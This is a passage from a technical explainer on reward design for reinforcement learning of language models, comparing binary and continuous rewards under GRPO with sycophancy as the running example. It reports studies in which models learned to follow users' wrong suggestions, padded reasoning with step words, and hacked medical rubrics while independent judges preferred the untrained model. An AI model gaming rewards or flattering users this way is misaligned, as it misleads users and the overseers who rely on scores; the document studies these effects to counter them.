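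The drawback is that GRPO doesn't distinguish a small real difference from a small error. If half a group scores 0.70 and the other half 0.71, the advantages are ±1, just as they would be if the scores were 0 and 1. Suppose a grader's scores contain random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The next table shows what happens as the replies become more alike in true quality, assuming the group's measured spread matches its expected value.

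| Spread of true quality | Share of the advantages' variance due to error | Factor by which the division enlarges score differences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 6% | 4.9 |
| 0.05 | 50% | 14 |
| 0.01 | 96% | 20 |

The update in the last row is as large as the one in the first, but almost all of it is grading error. Random errors would partly cancel over many prompts and mainly waste computation, unlike the consistent preference for hedging in the clustering experiment.

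The number of reward levels limits how much dividing by the standard deviation can enlarge score differences. In a group of eight with a binary reward, the smallest nonzero standard deviation is 0.33, which occurs when one reply differs from the other seven, so the division multiplies differences by at most about 3. With the seven-level reward 1 − level/6, the smallest nonzero standard deviation is one sixth of that, and the factor can reach about 18. With a continuous score, only the tiny constant that the software adds to the denominator limits the factor. This is a more precise argument for using a few levels than the general complaint that fine distinctions are noisy.

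Binary rewards also have grading errors, but fewer and larger ones. If eight replies are all good and the grader wrongly fails one of them, that reply gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38. With an error rate of 2% per reply, about 15% of such groups would contain a mistake. A continuous score with any random error would produce a full-sized update from nearly every such group.

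Designers can also drop the division, which leaves the advantage as the reward minus the average. The 2023 paper by Razin and colleagues defines it this way for PPO. Scores of 0.70 and 0.71 then give advantages of ±0.005, a hundredth of what 0 and 1 would give, so groups whose scores differ only by noise have little influence.

But groups with small real differences lose influence too, and the size of a reward's steps again affects the size of the updates. In the group split between levels 5 and 6, the binary reward gives advantages of ±0.5, six times the graded reward's ±0.083. A designer using the graded reward could raise the learning rate to compensate, but that would also enlarge the updates from prompts whose replies cover the whole scale.

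With binary rewards alone, removing the division by the standard deviation mainly changes how much each prompt counts. If one reply in eight passes, its advantage falls by two thirds, from 2.65 to 0.875. If four in eight pass, their advantages fall by half, from 1 to 0.5. So a developer who removes the division to protect against noisy scores also makes the model learn somewhat less from prompts where it seldom corrects the user.

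A compromise is to keep the division but add a larger constant to the standard deviation. With a constant of 0.1, scores of 0.70 and 0.71 give advantages of about ±0.05, while scores of 0 and 1 still give ±0.83. The constant should roughly match the grader's typical error. The developer can estimate that error by having the grader score the same replies several times, though, as with averaged dropout scores, this won't reveal a bias that is the same every time.

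### When a yes or no moves a matter of degree

The variance of a reward shows whether training can change a model, but even a large change might leave sycophancy unchanged. For example, a reward for short replies could vary widely and have no effect on how much the model agrees with users. Predicting the effect on a particular trait also requires knowing how that trait relates to the replies that training makes more common.

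*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes that relation with the Price equation. George Price published the equation in 1970 to track how natural selection shifts a population's average for a trait between generations. In the version for language models, each reply has a trait score s, such as its level on the agreement scale, and a weight ω, which is its probability after an update divided by its probability before. A reply that has become twice as likely has a weight of 2.

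The average trait after the update is the old average with each reply counted ω times. Since the new probabilities must add up to 1, the average of ω is 1. The change in the average trait is therefore

$$\Delta \bar s = \mathbb{E}[\omega s] - \mathbb{E}[s] = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

The covariance is positive if replies with a high trait score tend to gain probability and negative if they tend to lose it. The full Price equation has a second term for changes in the trait scores. This term is zero for traits that a grader scores from the text, because a given reply is equally sycophantic whichever version of the model wrote it. The term can matter for traits measured inside the network, because training may change the model's representations.

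Under the ideal filter described earlier, all passing replies share one weight and all failing replies share another. The covariance then simplifies to

$$\Delta \bar s = \Delta p \times (\bar s_{\text{pass}} - \bar s_{\text{fail}})$$

where Δp is the change in the pass rate, and the bracket is the gap in average trait score between passing and failing replies before the update. In the earlier mix of four replies about antibiotics, the passing ones had an average level of 0.67 and the failing ones 5.14. The pass rate rose by 51 percentage points, so the average level fell by 0.51 × 4.48, or about 2.3 levels.

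A binary reward can change a graded trait a lot, as long as the pass rate changes and passing replies differ from failing ones in that trait. It can also change the trait in the wrong direction. If factually correct replies contain more compliments than incorrect ones, rewarding correctness makes compliments more common.

The next table applies the graded reward to the same mix of replies. The drift penalty has the same strength for both rewards, so the best possible reply gets a multiplier of 10 under either. Under the graded reward, the soft correction gets 6.8, the omission 2.2 and the endorsement 1.

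| Level | Before | After the binary reward | After the graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 27% | 29% |
| 1 | 20% | 54% | 40% |
| 4 | 30% | 8% | 19% |
| 6 | 40% | 11% | 12% |
| Average level | 3.8 | 1.5 | 1.9 |

The binary reward lowers the average level more than the graded reward does. It gives full marks to the soft correction and no credit to the reply that leaves out the key fact. The graded reward makes the remaining failures milder, with endorsements falling from 57% to 38% of them, but it leaves more failures overall. A graded trait therefore doesn't always need a graded reward. The binary reward does well here because 30% of the replies already pass and the pass mark falls in a wide gap between level 1 and level 4.

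GRPO's division changes the comparison again. As a simplification, suppose that a small update changes each reply's probability in proportion to its advantage. (A real update also tends to favour replies that were already common.) If η is the size of the step,

$$\Delta \bar s \approx \eta \cdot \operatorname{corr}(r, s) \cdot \operatorname{std}(s)$$

GRPO divides by the spread of the reward, so that spread drops out. This leaves the correlation between reward and trait, which runs from −1 to 1, and the spread of the trait among the model's replies. In the same mix, the graded reward has a correlation of −1 with the agreement level, because it is a linear function of that level, and the binary reward has a correlation of −0.92. So with GRPO, the graded reward lowers the average level slightly faster at first, but without the division, the binary reward does.

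The binary reward's correlation of −0.92 is only a small disadvantage, and a noisy grader could easily erase it. If the grader's level had a random error with a standard deviation of about 0.94 levels, the graded reward's correlation would also weaken to −0.92. The two rewards would then be equally good, provided that the grader could still tell passing replies from failing ones without mistakes. For the flattering model described earlier, which writes nothing below level 4, ordinary noise would never make the strict binary reward better, because that reward gives the model no signal.

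### A correct reward that trained sycophancy

Soubki and colleagues tested the Price equation directly on sycophancy. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic such as (36 + 22) × 6. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct, which a program could check without error.

The researchers varied how often the suggestions in training were right (10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time) and added a condition with no suggestions. They ran each condition with three random seeds. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight responses per question. To measure sycophancy, they showed each model 512 other questions with two different wrong suggestions, and compared how often it chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt suggested it and when the prompt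 suggested something else.

Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong suggestion. When the training suggestions were right only 10% or 25% of the time, or there were none, changing the suggestion had almost no effect by the end of training. This is probably because copying a suggestion is rewarded as often as the suggestion is right. With four options, copying suggestions that are right a quarter of the time is rewarded no more often than guessing, but copying ones that are right half the time can earn a model that is weak at arithmetic more reward than working out the answer.

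Averaged over the seeds, the Price estimate was within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition. A separate simulation, in which the researchers could calculate everything exactly, gave similar results. A trait rose when it was positively correlated with the quality that earned rewards and fell when the correlation was negative. If no response showed the trait at the start, selection could not change it.

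The reward in the arithmetic experiment was binary and accurate, and it did not favor agreement. The problem was in the training prompts, where agreeing with the user too often coincided with being correct. A continuous reward for correctness could have had the same effect. This supports the earlier point that one-sided material can matter more than the kind of score, and it shows why developers should measure sycophancy even when training on something else.

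The Price equation accounts for changes that have already happened. Calculating ω requires the model's probabilities before and after each update, and the researchers don't claim to forecast a whole run from its starting point. Every suggestion in the evaluation was wrong, so following one would never have earned a reward there. The habit of following suggestions came from the training prompts, through the weights that all prompts share. The equation measures how much of the habit carried over, but it doesn't explain why the model generalised in that way.

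*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The framework is meant to help developers find the cause of an unwanted trait and intervene there.

Soubki and colleagues suggest one such intervention, subtracting λ times the unwanted trait's score from the task reward. They didn't test it, but a simple calculation shows how large λ would have to be in their arithmetic setting. Suppose suggestions are right half the time and the model gets 30% of the questions right on its own. Always following the suggestion earns 0.5 on average, and ignoring it earns 0.3. If the model loses λ whenever it follows a wrong suggestion, always following earns 0.5 − 0.5λ, so it remains the better strategy until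 λ reaches 0.4.

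## What happens to the signal as the model improves

A penalty for sycophancy changes a model only while the model still writes replies that incur it. As training succeeds, those replies become rare and nearly every reply gets the same high score. A continuous reward keeps separating replies for a while after a binary reward has stopped doing so, but as the real differences between replies shrink, grading errors account for more of the differences in score.

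### How a binary reward goes quiet

Suppose each reply to a prompt passes with probability p, independently of the others. A group of G replies teaches the model nothing if all of them pass or all of them fail, and the chance of that is

$$P(\text{uniform}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

The table applies the formula to groups of eight replies. The last column shows the average number of replies the grader must score to find a mixed group, which is eight divided by the chance that a group is mixed.

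| Pass rate | Uniform groups | Replies per mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 8 |
| 90% | 43% | 14 |
| 95% | 66% | 24 |
| 99% | 92% | 104 |
| 99.9% | 99.2% | about 1,000 |

Larger groups don't reduce the number of replies needed to get a mixed group, one with both passes and failures. At a pass rate of 99%, a group of 64 contains a failure 47% of the time, so getting one mixed group takes 135 replies on average.

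Uniform groups are common. Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, trained two Qwen3 models on mathematics and found that these groups made up roughly 30% to 99% of each batch. They are most common at the start, when the model fails nearly everything, and near the end, when it solves nearly everything. *DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and two universities, reports that the share of prompts for which every response was correct kept rising throughout training.

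The average update also shrinks as the pass rate rises. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that with a binary reward, the size of GRPO's update on a prompt is proportional to the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For groups of eight, that standard deviation averages 0.46 at a pass rate of 50% and 0.026 at 99%, about an eighteenth as large.

This makes rare sycophancy hard to train away. A model that endorses false claims in one of every hundred replies would still do so 10,000 times in a million conversations, but 92% of its training groups contain no example to learn from. The drift penalty still acts on every group. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* tested this on 190 maths problems that a model had either always or never solved in 512 attempts, and found that the penalty dominated the updates.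 In training against sycophancy, the penalty usually pulls the model back towards its more sycophantic starting behaviour. In the earlier example of the ideal filter, a multiplier of 10 raised corrections from 30% of replies to 81%. Reaching 99% would take a multiplier of 231, which requires a much weaker penalty.

The remaining failing grades are also less reliable. Suppose a judge mislabels 2% of sycophantic replies and 2% of good ones. If 20% of replies are sycophantic, 92% of the replies it fails are actually sycophantic. If only 1% are sycophantic, that share drops to 33%, and most of the penalties fall on good replies.

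### How a continuous reward fills with noise

With a continuous reward, scores bunch near the top of the scale as the model improves, but the grader's errors stay the same size. If the errors are unrelated to quality, the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences is

$$\text{share} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}$$

Here σ_true is the standard deviation of true quality within the group, and σ_noise is the standard deviation of the grading error. Suppose σ_noise is again 0.05. Early in training, σ_true might be 0.20, close to the spread of the eight replies about antibiotics, and later it might fall to 0.03.

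$$\frac{0.20^2}{0.20^2 + 0.05^2} = 94\% \qquad\qquad \frac{0.03^2}{0.03^2 + 0.05^2} = 26\%$$

GRPO's division keeps the updates at full size, so most of each one is now error. Under the approximation used earlier, average quality improves in proportion to the spread in true quality times the correlation between score and quality. That correlation is the square root of the share of score variance that comes from true quality, so it falls from 0.97 to 0.51, and progress per step drops to about a thirteenth. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result, that for a given amount of noise, the minimum error in GRPO's estimate of the right update rises tenfold when the reward variance falls to a tenth.

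If a model corrects the user plainly in 97% of replies and softly in the other 3%, the true spread under the reward 1 − level/6 is about 0.03. In 78% of groups of eight replies, every reply is a plain correction. On those groups, neither a binary reward that separates plain from soft corrections nor an error-free seven-level reward gives any signal, but a noisy continuous score still produces a full-sized update.

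Continuous rewards therefore also lose variance as the model improves. They stay useful for longer than a binary reward with a lenient pass mark, as in the earlier antibiotics example. But the signal still fades as the differences between passing replies disappear, and the designer gets less warning than with a binary reward because the advantages never drop to zero.

Dividing by each group's standard deviation can badly destabilize training. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, the reward was the average of many people's choices, and a single vote out of 40 could produce the same advantage as a unanimous one. One run on a Llama model diverged after about 850 steps, and its KL divergence from the starting model rose from 0.6 to 47. Dividing by the whole batch's standard deviation instead let training with this reward keep improving. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in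 Language Model Generations* (2025) found that dropping the division altogether improved results when the reward was fine-grained and noisy, but made little difference on mathematics with an exact binary reward.

### Three reasons for a shrinking spread

Scores can converge because the trait is nearly gone, because the grader can't tell good replies apart, or because the model now writes almost the same reply every time. Only the first is a success, and a training curve can look the same in all three cases.

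| Cause | Planted replies of known quality | The model's own replies | What an independent judge finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trait is nearly gone | The grader separates them | Wording varies | Few failures, even on harder prompts |
| The grader can't separate good replies | The grader gives mild failures and good replies similar scores | Wording varies | Differences that the grader missed |
| The replies have become alike | The grader separates them | Nearly identical | The same strengths and faults every time |

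A developer can test the grader by taking a good correction and adding a sentence that subtly reassures the user that the pills might help anyway. If the grader gives both versions the same score, its high scores are weak evidence that the model has improved.

The random error found by regrading replies also gives an estimate of the true spread. If a group's scores have a standard deviation of 0.058 and the error is 0.05, the true spread is about √(0.058² − 0.05²), or 0.03.

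*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) found that nearly all uniform groups in training with rubrics came from rubrics whose criteria every response now met, and almost none came from rubrics that rejected everything. This leaves open whether the responses had become excellent or the rubrics had become too easy for them.

Two common measures of whether replies have become alike are entropy, which is how uncertain the model is about each next word, and Self-BLEU, which is how many phrases its replies share. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tracked both while training a Qwen maths model, and found that entropy fell on all prompts but more on those resembling the training material. A graded reward doesn't prevent replies from becoming alike. *Pressure, What Pressure?* used one against sycophancy, and without safeguards its model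 began giving short, hedging answers. Their average length fell below 60 tokens by step 400, and the spread of rewards within groups collapsed. The paper dealt with this by fine-tuning the model on good answers first and strengthening the drift penalty.

### Restoring variety

If the replies have become alike, a better grader won't help, because there are few differences to score. *DAPO* traces part of the problem to the cap on each update. With the usual cap of 20%, a word with a probability of 1% can rise to at most 1.2% in one step, while the cap hardly restrains a word that is already at 90%. Raising the upper limit to 28% lets unlikely words gain more probability in each step. This change improved the model's score from 36 to 38 points on AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems.

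Another option is to raise the sampling temperature, which makes the model's wording more random. Razin and colleagues found this inadequate as a general solution, but *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) adjusts the temperature for each prompt according to that prompt's history. The method improved both average and majority-vote scores on several maths benchmarks. Either approach works with any kind of reward, because it changes the replies and not the scoring. However, replies can differ in wording without differing in stance, and eight differently worded endorsements still earn the same score.

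### Discarding uniform groups

The best-known remedy for binary rewards is dynamic sampling, which means drawing prompts and discarding groups whose responses all got the same reward until the batch is full of mixed groups. In *DAPO*, this raised the AIME 2024 score from 42 to 50, the largest gain from any of its changes. *DAPO* added it last, so the gain is its effect on top of the others.

*DAPO* reports that training reached the same performance sooner despite the extra sampling, which can be substantial. *Confucius3-Math* (2025) needed three to nine times as many samples per batch. In the larger of Le and colleagues' experiments, dynamic sampling took 5.3 times as many responses as GRPO for the same number of updates. At the start, when the model solved only about 2% of problems, filling a batch took about 50 times as many.

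*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that dynamic sampling also steers training towards prompts of middling difficulty, and proposes drawing more responses for hard prompts instead of discarding them. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) shows that on hard prompts, dynamic sampling amplifies the push against wrong answers far more than the push towards right ones.

When sycophancy is rare, the filter also concentrates the grader's mistakes, because it keeps only groups in which the grader failed at least one reply. With the judge described above and a true sycophancy rate of 1%, two thirds of the failures in the retained groups would be false alarms. The designer can fix this with little extra grading by getting a second verdict on only the failed replies. If the errors are independent, counting a failure only when both verdicts agree raises the share of genuine failures from 33% to 96%.

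Continuous scores need a different filter, because they are almost never exactly equal. *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025) keeps only groups whose reward variance exceeds a minimum. The minimum should depend on the grader's noise. If the grader's error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, a cutoff at a group standard deviation of 0.066 removes 95% of the groups of eight replies whose scores differ only because of noise. The same cutoff keeps about 60% of the groups in which one reply is a full level worse than the other seven.

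### Learning from uniform groups

Le and colleagues take the opposite approach and use uniform groups for training. If every answer is correct, their method gives every word a positive advantage, and if every answer is wrong, it gives none a positive one. The size depends on the model's entropy H at that word:

$$A_t = \begin{cases} \alpha H_t & \text{if all pass} \\ -\alpha\,(H_{\max} - H_t) & \text{if all fail} \end{cases}$$

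Here α is a constant and H_max is the highest entropy in the response. The highest-entropy words get the largest reward in a passing answer and the smallest penalty in a failing one, on the theory that the model's line of reasoning is set at those points. With the same number of responses as GRPO, the method raised average accuracy on six maths benchmarks by 2.84 points for the smaller model and 5.15 for the larger.

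Two later tests, both in papers that propose competing methods, were less encouraging. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) added the method to its own version of GRPO on two small Qwen3.5 models and gained only 0.1 to 0.3 points. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) trained a model on uniform groups alone, and its average score fell from 62.3 to 61.3. The paper's explanation is that a model's uncertainty about a word doesn't show whether the word helped or hurt.

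The method is also poorly suited to sycophancy, because when every reply in a group passes, it reinforces everything in those replies, including any compliments. It needs a pass mark too, since otherwise it is unclear whether to encourage or discourage a group of replies that all score 0.7.

*Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) keeps the comparison between responses and adds artificial ones with a reward of zero to groups in which every answer is correct. Adding one to a group of eight gives the correct answers an advantage of +0.33 and the artificial one −2.67. Adding eight gives the correct answers +0.97, although, according to the paper, larger advantages don't bring better performance. The method can work with binary or continuous rewards. A developer could add a reply that plans a course of antibiotics, but the model hardly ever writes such text, so making it less likely achieves little.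 A real failure saved from earlier in training would probably be more like the failures that remain.

### Harder prompts

Two very different models can both have an average pass rate of 99%. One might fail 1% of the time on every prompt, while the other never fails on 95% of prompts and fails 20% of the time on the rest. For the first model, only 8% of groups of eight responses will contain both passes and failures, whichever prompts the developer picks. For the second, 83% of groups will be mixed on its difficult prompts, so it can keep learning efficiently if training concentrates on them.

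Finding those prompts seems feasible. *Act Only When It Pays* found that when the model learned nothing from a prompt in one pass through the data, it usually learned nothing from it in the next few, so a program can skip such prompts before generating any responses. *Prompt replay* (2026) stores prompts of useful difficulty and returns to them later. This greatly reduced the number of uniform groups, and the model reached high accuracy sooner, but the ordinary method eventually caught up. Reusing prompts may therefore save time without raising final accuracy.

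New prompts could add more signal. The antibiotics user might say that the pills worked last winter, mention that a doctor prescribed them, or object three times to being corrected. If this lowers the pass rate from 99% to 80%, the share of uniform groups falls from 92% to 17%. A continuous reward also benefits, provided the harder conversations don't confuse the grader, because the replies differ more in quality while the grader's error stays about the same. To keep the training balanced, the new set should include equally persistent users who are right.

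### Refreshing the grader

When good replies still differ in ways the grader can't detect, the grader needs to improve. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that errors at the top of the scale matter most. They assume that the starting model's replies are spread evenly in quality from 0 to 1, and show that, after ideal training, a reply at position u on the reward's scale counts in proportion to e^(u/β), where β is the strength of the drift penalty. With β = 0.1, the top tenth of replies carries 63% of the weight and the bottom half less than 1%.

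Their rubrics were weakest in exactly that region. GPT-4.1 wrote an initial rubric for each prompt, and the researchers tested whether it picked the response that GPT-4.1 itself preferred. It did so for 66.2% of pairs from a weaker model but only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one, with ties counting as errors. To improve the rubrics, they repeated two steps before training began:

1. Score a pool of strong responses with the current rubric and take the top two.
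2. Ask a language model what distinguishes them, and add that to the rubric.

In one medical example, two responses tied until the rubric gained a criterion about recommending urgent imaging. In the antibiotics example, a new criterion could give an early correction a higher reward than a late one.

After refinement with four pairs of strong responses, accuracy on the difficult comparisons rose to 49.2%. When the pairs came from a diverse set of models, policies trained with GRPO also won more often against a fixed opponent, with the win rate rising from 21.7% to 34.4% in medicine and from 37.2% to 49.6% in finance. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged these contests, so some of the gain may reflect its biases, but scores on HealthBench also rose, from 0.300 to 0.351. In longer runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and then got rapidly worse, while those trained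 on the refined rubrics maintained their performance much longer.

Several projects in 2026 update the rubric during training instead. *RARE* (2026), which trains a model to write scripts, counted how many of the original criteria had at some point given all eight scripts in a group full credit. The count rose faster later in training. *RARE* then split training into two branches at each of three checkpoints and continued each branch for 20 steps, one with the original rubric and one with a revised rubric. The revised rubric led to higher final scores all three times.

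A rubric that keeps changing may start to reward differences that don't matter. *EvoRubric* (2026) removes criteria that every response meets, but warns that a criterion can separate responses and still impose an unsupported requirement. In sycophancy training, such a criterion might favour the harshest of eight sound corrections. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) accepts a new criterion only if meeting it correlates with a correct answer. This test works for factual sycophancy but not for praise of a poem. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria in response to the model's errors but keeps the rubric's original requirements fixed, which seems the safer approach for a trait that training can overcorrect.

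Either kind of reward can use a refreshed rubric. A binary reward could require a reply to meet the new criterion to pass, while a graded reward would count it toward the total. Retraining a reward model on pairs of good replies serves the same purpose but probably takes more data. Zhang and colleagues found that 5,000 responses from stronger models didn't help their reward model guide the policy.

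### When to stop

Sometimes the signal fades because training has succeeded. A developer can check this with new prompts, including difficult ones, and a judge that was not used in training. If 300 independent replies contain no failures, the true failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 replies without a failure.

A rising reward alone does not justify more training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a model trained on medical rubrics with its starting version. Judges who applied the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but equally capable judges without the rubric preferred the starting version on 78.4%. The rubric rewarded completeness more directly than it penalised long-windedness, factual drift and irrelevance. If independent judgements get worse while the reward rises, the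 developer should stop training and return to an earlier version.

After training against sycophancy stops, the sycophancy reward can stay in place, because training on other goals could bring the trait back. Keeping a binary reward poses little risk to the model's behaviour, since it has no effect until a reply fails. But when every reply passes, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can magnify whatever other rewards remain. Suppose the total reward is 1 for passing the sycophancy check plus 0.01 times a warmth score. In a group with both passes and failures, the check determines almost all of the advantages. Once all eight replies pass, warmth alone determines them, and they are about as large as before. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) found the same effect in groups where every attempt failed. A tiny extra reward supplied most of the variance, and the division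 turned it from harmless to catastrophic.

Dropping the division can also cause problems when there are several rewards. *GDPO* (2026) tested this on a task with separate rewards for accuracy and format, and the share of correctly formatted answers was 76% with the division and zero without it. Normalising each reward separately raised the share to 81%. If the designer applies the weight of 0.01 after this normalisation, warmth contributes about ±0.01 to the advantage instead of ±1.

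A noisy continuous reward keeps producing a training signal as the model improves, so the designer has to turn that signal off. One way is to give full marks to every reply above an acceptable score, such as 0.9. A plan for taking the pills still gets a different reward from a neutral description, but the model no longer gets a higher reward for making an already plain correction blunter.

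## What comparisons on the same task found

Researchers who train the same model on the same task with two different rewards usually change both the reward's resolution (how many different values it can take) and its content (what it measures). For example, if one reward is a pass mark for correct answers and the other is a sliding score for fluent ones, a gap between the two trained models doesn't show whether resolution or content caused it.

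### Maths with an answer key

Sahoo (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on GSM8K with four rewards. The "hard" reward gave 1 for a right answer and a small bonus for using the requested format, with the total capped at 1. The continuous reward was a weighted sum of four parts: how close the final number was to the right one, how predictable the text was to a language model, how much the working looked like reasoning, and whether the working agreed with the answer. The other two rewards changed gradually during training, one from hard to continuous and the other from continuous to hard.

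The model trained with the hard reward solved 40% of test problems, compared with 33% for both mixtures and 28% for the continuous reward. The continuous reward's design probably explains much of the gap. If the right answer is 42, an answer of 40 keeps 95% of the credit for relative error, although in school maths it is wrong. The reasoning part of the reward counted length, step words and mathematical symbols, so the model could raise its score by writing "first" and "second". In Sahoo's logs, the model quickly maximised easy parts such as predictability but struggled to improve correctness.

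The experiment is also small, with one random seed, 200 training steps and 100 test problems. If two models were equally good, a gap of 12 points or more between them would still appear about 7% of the time. The scores are also suspiciously low. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, measured 91.1% on GSM8K for Qwen3-4B before training it themselves. A tight token limit can produce such low scores. In Verma's tests, a Qwen3 model used all 512 of its allowed tokens on thinking and never reached its answer, but it scored about 90% on a repaired test. The continuous reward alone reached its best accuracy as early as the mixtures did and was more stable than either, although Sahoo writes in the abstract that the mixtures improved speed and stability.

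A continuous reward does better when it comes from a grader trained for the task. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 maths problems using a program's 0/1 verdict on the final answer, the score from AceMath-7B-RM (a reward model for mathematics), or a combination of the two. Each cell below gives the average score on four tests that a program can mark easily, then the average on two that it can't, which a language model marked. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 48.2 and 47.1.

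| Training problems | Program's 0/1 verdict | Reward model's score | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 58.3 / 57.1 | 56.4 / 54.6 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
| Hard to check | 47.4 / 54.2 | 55.1 / 53.7 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
| Half of each | 56.1 / 58.9 | 55.1 / 54.0 | 58.8 / 64.1 |

The binary reward beat the reward model where the program could check answers reliably. Training with it on hard-to-check problems left the model slightly worse on the easy tests than before training. Tao and colleagues measured the likely cause on 750 answers to hard-to-check problems. The program passed no wrong answers but failed 32% of the right ones, often because they were in an unexpected form. With a pass mark of 1 on its own scale, the reward model failed 8% of the right answers but passed 46% of the wrong ones.

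The reward model's lead on hard-to-check problems may be smaller than the table suggests. Its scores on all four easy tests are exactly the same in the second and third rows, so one set may be a copying error. When Tao and colleagues repeated the experiment with another model, OctoThinker-8B, the reward model led the program by only 0.8 points on the easy tests and 3.1 on the hard ones.

The combination beat both single rewards on every average, for both models. The program's pass or fail result sets the band, and the reward model's score sets the position within it. With a band width of 0.05 either side, failed answers score between −0.05 and 0.05 and passed answers between 0.95 and 1.05. Every failed answer therefore scores far below every passed one, but a group in which every answer fails still produces an update.

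This is good evidence for using two graders but weaker evidence for resolution, because the reward model also adds information that the program doesn't have. The combination also gave more weight to prompts on which the reward model's scores varied more. Without that weighting, the combination kept about two thirds of its advantage over the program alone.

Graded rewards seem to matter most among failed answers. When the researchers graded only the failed answers and gave every passed answer the same reward, the average on the easy tests rose from 59.4 to 61.4 and the score on one of the hard tests from 62.2 to 68.4. This fits the argument that a struggling model needs rewards that separate its least bad replies from the rest. It also contrasts with the failure in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, where a tiny extra reward dominated the training signal in groups where every attempt failed.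 A small extra score can help in those groups if it tracks the quality of the attempt.

### Overlap with a reference

For some tasks, a program can measure how close an answer is to correct. Verma trained a model on RefCOCO, where the task is to draw a box around an object named by a phrase such as "the red cup on the left". The reward was the overlap score described at the start. A box of the right size scores 0.82 if it is shifted sideways by a tenth of its width and 0.33 if it is shifted by half. A reward for exact matches would give both boxes 0, but the graded score preserves the difference between answers in the same group. The average overlap rose from 0.32 to a peak of 0.88 at step 44 and ended at 0.79 at step 84.

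Verma's book is a practitioner's account based on logs of his own runs on one or a few graphics processors. It records failures that research papers often leave out, but many of its lessons come from single runs. He reports no binary run to compare with the RefCOCO one, so the result shows that a graded reward can work there, but not that it works better than a binary one. Overlap was a nearly ideal thing to reward, since a model can only increase it by locating the object more accurately. Even so, the program needed a guard against malformed boxes, whose negative areas would have produced nonsense rewards.

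The same idea failed in Verma's search agent, a 4-billion-parameter model that answers questions by searching a collection of documents. Its reward was F1, the word-overlap score. During training, F1 stayed at about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Verma also reports that training collapsed with F1 alone but not with a mixture of rewards, and that the agent made excessive tool calls without rewards for its behaviour. His remedy was to count the rewards for good behaviour only when the agent had solved the task.

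F1 can rise while accuracy falls. Suppose the answer to a question is equally likely to be "Marie Curie" or "Lise Meitner". A model that picks one averages 0.50 on both F1 and exact match. If it answers "Marie Curie or Lise Meitner", two of its five words are correct and it has included the whole reference, so its F1 is always 0.57 and its exact match is always 0. F1 therefore gives a higher reward for naming both than for picking one. Verma's agent may have raised its F1 differently, but any way of raising F1 without raising accuracy depends on the difference between sharing words with the reference and being correct.

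*Crossing the Reward Bridge* compared a graded reward, based on word overlap, with a binary one by training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 school maths questions and, separately, on 30,000 university exam questions from dozens of subjects. The binary reward was 1 if the response contained the reference answer. The graded reward was the number of words the response and reference shared, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. The binary reward did better with all three training algorithms, by 10 to 16 points in maths and 4 to 10 points on the exam questions. With one algorithm, the graded reward left the model worse at maths than before training.

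The graded rule penalises explanation. If the reference is "Marie Curie", the correct response "The discovery was made by Marie Curie" scores 2/7, or 0.29, and the wrong response "Pierre Curie" scores 1/3. The binary rule ranks them correctly. Although it is coarser, it did better here because it measured the right thing and the graded rule did not.

### One judge, two kinds of score

*Crossing the Reward Bridge* also has the cleanest comparison of binary and continuous rewards. A language model judged whether the last line of each response matched the reference answer. The reward was either the judge's yes-or-no verdict or the probability it gave to "yes", the shortcut suggested earlier. The judge was either Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct or a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the larger model's verdicts. Each cell gives the percentage correct in maths, then on the exam questions.

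| Algorithm | Judge | Yes/no reward | Probability reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 72B | 62.7 / 26.6 | 62.3 / 30.3 |
| REINFORCE | 7B | 62.5 / 27.3 | 62.2 / 31.2 |
| REINFORCE++ | 72B | 61.6 / 30.3 | 61.2 / 28.8 |
| REINFORCE++ | 7B | 62.0 / 29.1 | 61.3 / 29.0 |
| RLOO | 72B | 61.6 / 28.4 | 62.4 / 30.6 |
| RLOO | 7B | 63.0 / 28.1 | 62.9 / 30.0 |

In maths, scores under the two rewards never differed by more than 0.8 points. The paper suggests this is because the judge's probabilities were already close to 0 or 1, which made the two rewards nearly the same. On the exam questions, where matching answers is harder, the probability reward raised scores by 2 to 4 points over the binary reward with two of the algorithms, but not with the third. Each result is a single figure with no measure of variation between runs, so the smaller gaps may be chance.

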